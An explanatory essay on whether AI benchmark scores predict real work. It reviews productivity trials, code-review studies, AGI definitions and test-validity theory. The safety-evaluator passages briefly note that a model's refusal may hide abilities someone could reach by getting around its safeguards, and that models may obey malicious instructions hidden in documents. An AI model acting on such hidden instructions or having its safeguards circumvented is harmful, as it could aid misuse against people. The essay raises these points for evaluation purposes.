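The 65% average also excludes a basic charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, and this change in practice is the strongest evidence of usefulness in the study. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay well below 100% even as AI does more of the work.

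Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), had the same outcome, although Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's general capabilities index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The record is compatible with the failure because the index compares models with one another, and no score on it marks the level of an acceptable employee. The index may still predict which models come closest to that level. In the October test, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, struggled even with clearly defined tasks, which fits their generally lower benchmark scores.

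Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and its staff set the standard. The results are strong evidence about Epoch's work, but a firm that needs routine charts might already be satisfied with the same models.

### Better models in the hands of professionals

Epoch's tests have AI work without people, whereas most firms use AI to help their employees. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much the choice of model matters when people work with AI. In the experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

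Merali (2025) describes a second experiment in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts with suppliers. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Merali again assigned people at random to use one of 13 models or no model. A participant earned $15 for an acceptable submission, and $30 if an expert grader gave it at least 5 out of 7.

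Access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Newer models helped more, and time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released. Merali estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute cut time per task by about 6%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.31).

For the analytical tasks, which needed no outside tools, Merali also had experts grade the quality of the answers the models gave on their own. These grades amount to scores on a small work benchmark, and they rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute. The weakest models averaged roughly 3.5 out of 7 and the strongest more than 6. But participants averaged about 4.3 whether they had a weak model or a strong one, compared with 3.5 for people without AI.

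In this experiment, a model's performance on the task alone did not predict the quality of the work professionals produced with it. People improved on the weak models' answers and made the strong models' answers worse. Merali suggests that people pull the output towards their own level. They may also have given the models less information than the researchers did when they tested the models alone. Laziness doesn't explain the drop in quality with the strong models well, because submitting the strongest model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

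On tasks that required several steps in other software, no model had a statistically significant effect on earnings per minute. This may be because the participants used a plain chat window with text input and little access to tools. The result could be quite different for an agent that opens the files and prepares the slides itself.

Merali estimates that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (0.199), the productivity gain on those tasks (1.751) and labour's share of costs (0.57). To get the productivity gain, he assumes that the 8% yearly saving continues for five years on top of the present gain (1.813/0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751).

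This looks too high even if the trend continues. Merali's method, taken from the economist Daron Acemoglu, requires the share of labour cost that AI saves, and that share can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.751 times as productive needs 1 − 1/2.751, or about 64%, less time for the same work. Replacing 1.751 with 0.64 lowers the total to about 7%. Neither figure accounts for the time firms need to adopt the models or for changes in what they produce.

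### Why time saved is hard to measure

AI's effect on working time depended heavily on who took part in METR's trials with software developers, though time saved seems easier to measure than quality. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so a fairly high score on a work benchmark coincided with a slowdown among expert users.

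The later trial began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include the possibility of no effect.

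METR considers the new estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because AI had become useful enough to interfere with the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

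The choice of which tasks to submit to an experiment can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 64, a saving of 36%. If the developer submits only those six, the experiment will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants did other work while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Comparing times also doesn't account for differences in the quality of the work or the amount of testing and documentation, which some participants said depended on whether they could use AI.

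These trials measured the effect of using AI but did not compare models with different benchmark scores, so they can't show whether a higher score leads to a larger saving.

### Twice as many code changes

Firms often count output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

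Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, using coworkers' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. They estimated that output at April 2026 usage levels was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Two other methods compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI. These gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods attribute too much of the increase to changes over time rather than to AI.

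The developers seem to have written more code. A public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues could not measure what the code accomplished. Without records of reported bugs, they also couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

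Much of the extra work went to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less, and more of their reviews were approvals without comment. The merge rate stayed nearly flat, but it is a worse criterion than before because code merged in 2026 had often not been read by any person.

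The company's data allow a rough test of whether better models produce larger gains. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, and both had looked like large advances on benchmarks. If those advances had carried over to the company's work, developers who used AI might have pulled further ahead of colleagues who didn't. He et al. found no clear sign of this after either release. The estimates are very imprecise because only 36 developers still worked without AI after Opus 4.6. Those developers may also have benefited from the new models through the AI review tools.

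The gap between producing code and achieving its purpose may be even larger. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa calculates that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The gain would be smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose.

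### Exams, games and the missing comparison

Researchers have rarely checked non-work tests against outcomes from real work. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) made the clearest attempt in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They argue that builders of medical benchmarks can and should test empirically whether licensing-exam questions measure what they are meant to. In proof-of-concept experiments, they used real clinical data to evaluate popular medical benchmarks and reported significant gaps in construct validity.

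This counts against treating a high exam score as proof that a model can handle patients' records. It doesn't show that work benchmarks do better, because a benchmark of simulated clinical notes might also have gaps when checked against the same data. Clinical records are also an imperfect standard, because they contain what doctors decided and wrote down, which is not always what was best for the patient.

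Games have had even less scrutiny of this kind. Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart suggest that models that do well may be better prepared for work on a computer. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, and averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks. Because the difficulty setting can change a model's score so greatly, the score alone can't show whether the model is good enough for a job. It might still show which of two models is better at the job, but Epoch has not reported testing this.

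The studies differ in what they checked and in the outcome they used:

| Study | What it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR, maintainers' reviews | A work benchmark | Whether maintainers would merge the code |
| Hong and colleagues | Models on an organisation's own tasks | Whether the work meets the standard for employees |
| Merali, 2025 | AI use, by model; also models working alone | Time, pay and expert grades |
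| Merali, 2024 | AI use, by model | Speed, pay and grades |
| METR, developer trials | Only AI use | Time per task |
| He and colleagues | Only AI use | Number of code changes, and how they were reviewed |
| Kwa | Only AI use | Estimated research output |
| Alaa and colleagues | Non-work tests (exam questions) | Clinical data |

None of these studies compares a work benchmark and a non-work test against the same criterion. METR's evidence that a work benchmark overstates acceptance and Alaa and colleagues' evidence that exams have gaps concern different work, models and outcomes, so they can't be combined to show which kind of test predicts better. Zhu's predictive test used a common set of models, but its outcomes were scores on other benchmarks.

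A direct comparison would score models released at about the same time on a puzzle benchmark and a work benchmark, then record how often clients accepted each model's work on new assignments. The assignments would have to differ from the work benchmark's tasks in the ways real work does, with vague requests and changes of plan. Otherwise the work benchmark would have an advantage merely because its tasks resembled the assignments.

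The main obstacle is the small number of models. Suppose the work benchmark correlated with clients' acceptance at 0.7 and the puzzle at 0.6, and the two tests correlated with each other at 0.79, the average that Zhu found among benchmarks. That difference would need roughly 90 unrelated models to reach statistical significance, and far fewer than that come out in a few months.

A cheaper study could use only pairs of models that the work benchmark and the puzzle rank in opposite orders. The pelican drawings produced a similar reversal with Qwen's small model and Claude Opus 4.7. Clients would compare work from both models without knowing which model produced it. If they usually preferred work from the model with the higher work benchmark score, that would be evidence that professional tasks measure something the puzzle doesn't.

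## How the purpose of a measurement changes the answer

If clients usually preferred work from models that rank higher on a work benchmark, a firm would have good reason to trust that benchmark when buying a model. Those preferences would not show whether the same model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, or why its scores on different tests rise together. In August 2026 Epoch AI listed nine questions it wants benchmarks to help answer. Epoch doesn't say who needs each answer, but the questions divide fairly naturally among a firm choosing a model, someone forecasting jobs, a scientist studying general ability and a safety evaluator.

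| Epoch's question, shortened | A test that bears on it | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do my job? | A real café that an AI agent owns and runs | Forecaster, firm |
| Is AI progressing where we expect a big economic impact? | Hacking, or operating a computer | Forecaster, safety evaluator |
| Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field? | The same models tested in many fields | Firm, forecaster |
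| Why do benchmark scores rise together? | The Epoch Capabilities Index | Scientist |
| Can AI do AI research? | Research tasks of various sizes | Safety evaluator |
| Can AI learn on the fly? | Repeated sessions of a board game | Scientist, safety evaluator |
| How much does longer thinking help? | The same task with more computing power | Scientist |
| How well does training carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Puzzles from an undisclosed game | Scientist |
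| Can AI come up with new ideas? | Open problems in mathematics | Scientist |

### A firm choosing a model

A medical supplier that wants a model to write quotations needs to know how often they will be wrong and what the mistakes will cost. Suppose model A costs $1 per quotation and gets 80% of them right, while model B costs $6 and gets 90% right. If fixing a faulty quotation costs $20, the expected cost per quotation is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = $5 with A and 6 + 0.1 × 20 = $8 with B, so the supplier should choose the less accurate model. If a faulty quotation costs $100 because some buyers go elsewhere, the expected cost is $21 with A and $16 with B, so the supplier should choose B.

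No public benchmark includes the supplier's costs. The best evidence is a trial on the supplier's past requests, and about 200 requests per model would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between scores of 80% and 90%. Public benchmarks are useful mainly for deciding which models to try. A puzzle benchmark could also be used for that if its scores predicted the results of such trials.

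Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models concentrate their limited resources on a few central fields, such as coding, and neglect many other valuable ones. If so, a supplier that used coding benchmarks to compare a commercial model with a free open-weight one would underestimate what it loses by choosing the free model.

Whether the gap between leading and low-budget models is growing can also depend on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading models with models trained on a small fixed budget. The gap shrinks in validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from its training, but on other metrics the leading models extend their lead forever.

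Two improving models can converge for a firm that needs short answers and diverge for one that runs long tasks. Suppose a weak model's chance of an error at each step of a task falls from 10% to 2%, and a strong model's falls from 5% to 0.5%. The gap in error rates, which matters for short answers, shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.5. But the average number of steps to the first error, which matters for long tasks, rises from 10 to 50 for the weak model and from 20 to 200 for the strong one, so that gap grows from 10 steps to 150.

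### A forecaster of jobs

A forecaster needs tests that cover most of an occupation's tasks and weight them to suit the forecast, along with results from several generations of models. Evidence about how people use the models matters at least as much. In Epoch's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Epoch would expect more labour-market disruption if they began handing over whole tasks.

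The AI-run café comes closer to testing a whole job than any set of files does, because its customers and suppliers can change their minds. But it is a single case, and nobody can rerun the same month with a different model. Epoch expects more tests like it, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of benchmarks.

Some abilities, such as clicking the right buttons on a screen, affect many jobs but are hardly ever a job on their own. Epoch guesses that fast, reliable computer use would increase AI adoption, since many people still use AI only through chat apps. So a forecaster might learn more from a test of clicking, even one set in a video game, than from another benchmark of legal briefs.

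### A scientist studying general ability

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that AI testing needs to move from checking whether a model can pass a practical test to identifying what underlying capability the test reveals. Paid tasks are often poorly suited to this because they combine several abilities. Writing a price quote takes reading, arithmetic, web searches and layout, so a bad quote doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

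A scientist would rather change one thing at a time. Epoch AI suggests that gains on its general index may come largely from models reasoning coherently over longer stretches of text. To test this, a scientist could give models the same logic puzzle with more and more clues, then check whether the length at which each model starts to fail predicts its place on the index. The puzzle wouldn't need to be useful to anyone, but the extra clues would have to make it longer without making it harder in some other way.

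The effect of longer thinking also needs a controlled test. According to Epoch, experiments so far show logarithmic gains at best. If each doubling of thinking time added 3 percentage points, raising a score from 60% to 90% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much computing. A firm can ignore an ability that costs so much to use, but a safety evaluator can't, because costs may fall.

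### A safety evaluator

Honesty matters in nearly every job, but a benchmark that grades only the finished file can miss it. To test for it, an evaluator could ask for a price quote on a product that is missing from the price list and check whether the model's reply states that the price is missing. No correct quote exists, so the task isn't useful work, but it tests honesty better than an ordinary request would.

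An evaluator also needs many such tests. If a model tells no lies in 300 of them, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of lying is still about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, it would tell about 10,000 lies over a million similar conversations.

The ability to help someone make a biological weapon has no lawful market, so a benchmark that weights tasks by wages gives it no weight. Tests of ordinary laboratory work provide some evidence about this ability because the skills overlap, but an evaluator has to interpret the scores differently than a firm would. For example, a model's refusal may hide an ability that someone could use by getting around the safeguards.

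Low success rates are also less reassuring. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts is useless for writing quotations. But if a criminal can make 20 independent attempts and tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Epoch AI points out that tests before release can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model improves with practice afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5 improved with practice at Epoch's board game, so evaluators have a reason to test models after practice as well as on their first attempt.

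A safety evaluator also needs some tests of paid work, because AI research is a well-paid job and a model that could automate it might lead to runaway growth in capabilities. Epoch thinks a good set of research tasks would give early warning of this. But the most important research happens inside AI companies, where outsiders can see little of it, and reproducing it at a realistic scale takes expensive hardware.

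### The same benchmark under different names

All four users may first see a score in a company's announcement of a new model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. LiveCodeBench was one of the most popular. Its builders describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

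Coding problems take reasoning, but calling a coding test a reasoning test makes a broader claim, which needs more evidence. The label can also lead readers to commit what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is treating two things as the same because they share a name. If a coding test and a chemistry test are both listed under reasoning, readers may assume that they measure the same ability.

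GPQA's questions were written for experiments on how people can supervise AI when they can't easily check its answers. But developers cite the benchmark in announcements as evidence of what a model can do, often under broad headings such as "reasoning". About 90% of the questions in the Diamond set, the version they usually cite, are on chemistry and physics.

The announcements are also a poor basis for comparing models, since 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, such as whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document. Developers tend to report those results in separate documents called model cards, which the study left out.

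Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to measure it. The evidence of inconsistent labelling is strong because it comes from the developers' own words. But it doesn't establish a motive, and some of the inconsistency could arise because different teams write different announcements.

### Two definitions of artificial general intelligence

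The broadest claim made from benchmark scores is that AI is approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, which METR dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". On this definition, the domain to be measured is paid work as a whole. A quotation is a small sample of that work, and a drawing of a pelican is at best indirect evidence of the ability to do it.

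Even a very high GDPval score would not show that a system meets the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. The win-or-tie rate includes ties, but the Charter requires AI to outperform people. The Charter also requires systems to be highly autonomous, and a system that needs a professional to write a detailed request is not. What counts as "most" work also depends on how one weights occupations.

The main objection is that economic value depends on prices as well as on what a system can do. If AI made quotations almost free, writing them might no longer count as valuable work, even though the models would be just as good at it. A definition based on value can also become one based on revenue. The Decoder relayed a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required AGI to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. A very capable system could miss that target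 because competitors kept prices low.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the human mind instead, defining AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Its score covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The tests include recalling the gist of a story and spotting what is wrong with a picture. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

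Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are not measuring specialised, economically valuable know-how or directly predicting automation. Recalling a story is therefore part of what they measure, but knowing how to price medical equipment is not. Under their definition, a benchmark can measure AGI directly without including any paid work, and testing paid work measures AGI only indirectly.

The main objection is that tests designed around differences between people may not suit AI. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the paper's authors, told Stanford HAI that the traits that explain AI models' behaviour may well be very different from human ones. A person who couldn't store new memories would struggle in almost any job, but a model with an equally low memory score might manage by keeping notes in a file.

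*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also challenges the plain average, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. It recalculates the scores with different values of an exponent p. The standard formula for such an average, with each domain score s running from 0 to 1, is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. Smaller values of p penalise weak areas more. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 scores about 49%, and as p approaches 0, its score falls to 0 because it scored zero on memory.

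The two definitions also differ on initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the ability-based definition highly for its clear comparison group and long tradition of test construction, but points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. The Charter settles this by requiring autonomy.

Some benchmark builders treat general ability and economic effect as closely connected. Baack and colleagues report that the builders of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, want to track progress towards "Expert AGI". This is a level in a Google DeepMind framework at which AI matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to the framework, industries could then start to substitute AI for human labour. That prediction may be right, but scores on exam questions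 are not enough to support it without evidence from work.

No test result could prove either definition wrong, because each is a decision about what to measure. Choosing a definition settles whether AGI tests must sample paid work or predict performance at it. They must under the Charter's definition, but not under the ability-based one or Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

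### Whether a test's consequences affect its validity

Some researchers worry that scoring AI against unaided workers encourages developers to replace those workers. Testing theorists disagree about whether such an effect would make a benchmark less valid.

In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) separated the scientific question of whether a test measures what people take it to measure from the ethical question of whether they should use it for a given purpose, which depends on the social consequences. By 1995 Messick had brought both questions into a single concept of validity, partly because the name of a construct carries values. For example, calling something a test of "competence" already encourages people to act on the scores.

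Messick thought a bad consequence counts against the validity of a test's use only if it comes from a flaw in the test, such as leaving out part of the construct. Bad consequences of an accurate score are a problem for social policy.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Consequences play no part in this definition. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) treat when and how to use test scores as an ethical question, separate from what validity means. Shepard (2016) replies that testers can examine a test's intended and unintended effects within a validity framework.

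Suppose an insurer dismisses its claims staff because a model has a high GDPval score, then finds that the model can't handle incomplete claims. Messick would count this against the validity of using the score that way, because GDPval leaves out vague requests. If the model handles the claims well, the staff still lose their jobs, but Messick would treat this as a matter of social policy. Borsboom and colleagues would treat both cases as questions about use, so they would agree with Messick that the job losses don't make the test invalid in the second case, where the score is accurate.

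Borsboom and colleagues' definition is stricter in another respect. If the going rate for quotations doubled, a model's quotations would be worth more, but its benchmark score would stay the same. Under their definition, the scores therefore can't be a valid measure of economic value, although they could be a valid measure of skill at professional tasks. The general factor would also fail the definition if scores rise together only because companies train models separately in every field, since there would be no single ability for it to measure.

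The worry about replacement applies to developers as well as employers. Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) traces the goal of human-like AI to Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game", in which a machine tries to give answers that people can't tell from a human's. Andreas Haupt argues in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* that if researchers measure how well models do human tasks, models will improve at those tasks and not at working with people. Baack and colleagues add that developers often imply, through the benchmarks they highlight, that their models could replace human labour.

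The argument is plausible, since benchmarks influence what researchers work on. But none of these sources measures how much changing a benchmark changes what developers build, and companies would have a financial reason to automate work even without benchmarks. By Messick's rule, the effect is a validity problem only for some claims. A test without workers leaves out part of the construct if a developer presents the score as evidence that a model helps workers, but not if the claim is about what the model can do alone.

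### Scoring people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The tester specifies who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes the performance of a person working with model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

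where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Setting K to 0 gives the person's performance alone, and setting L to 0 gives the model's. Testers can then report how much each gains from the other.

Suppose sales representatives working alone write an acceptable quotation 60% of the time. Model A alone manages 70% and model B 60%. The representatives reach 75% with A's help, but 85% with help from B, which shows where it found each price. A benchmark that tests models alone would rank A first, although B is more useful to these representatives. The effect was milder in Merali's second experiment, where professionals' work was about equally good whichever model they used.

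*CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming by testing people alone, models alone and both together. Of the 15 participants who did best, 12 reported relying on AI for high-level strategy, and experts who analysed the logs found a pattern consistent with those reports. This doesn't show that relying on AI this way caused their success, because better programmers may be more likely to do it.

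The method is slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 75%, a tester would need roughly 1,250 independent quotations per model. At 20 minutes each, comparing two models would take more than 800 hours of skilled work, and newer models might replace both before the study ended. Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges this, and adds that results are harder to reproduce and that many machine learning teams lack experience designing experiments. Simulated users would be cheaper, but researchers don't yet widely trust any. The lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

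Researchers already have trouble comparing AI with people, which is a simpler task. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, which reviews 115 such comparisons, argues that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the differences reliably. A centaur evaluation has the same problems, and its results also depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI.

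A firm whose staff will work with the model has the most to gain from this kind of test. A safety evaluator can use the same design to find out whether a model makes a novice better at a dangerous task, but would still need to test agents that act without supervision. The design can also show how much each extra minute of human time adds to the result. That would not necessarily protect jobs, because an employer who learns that the last ten minutes add almost nothing has a reason to stop paying for them.
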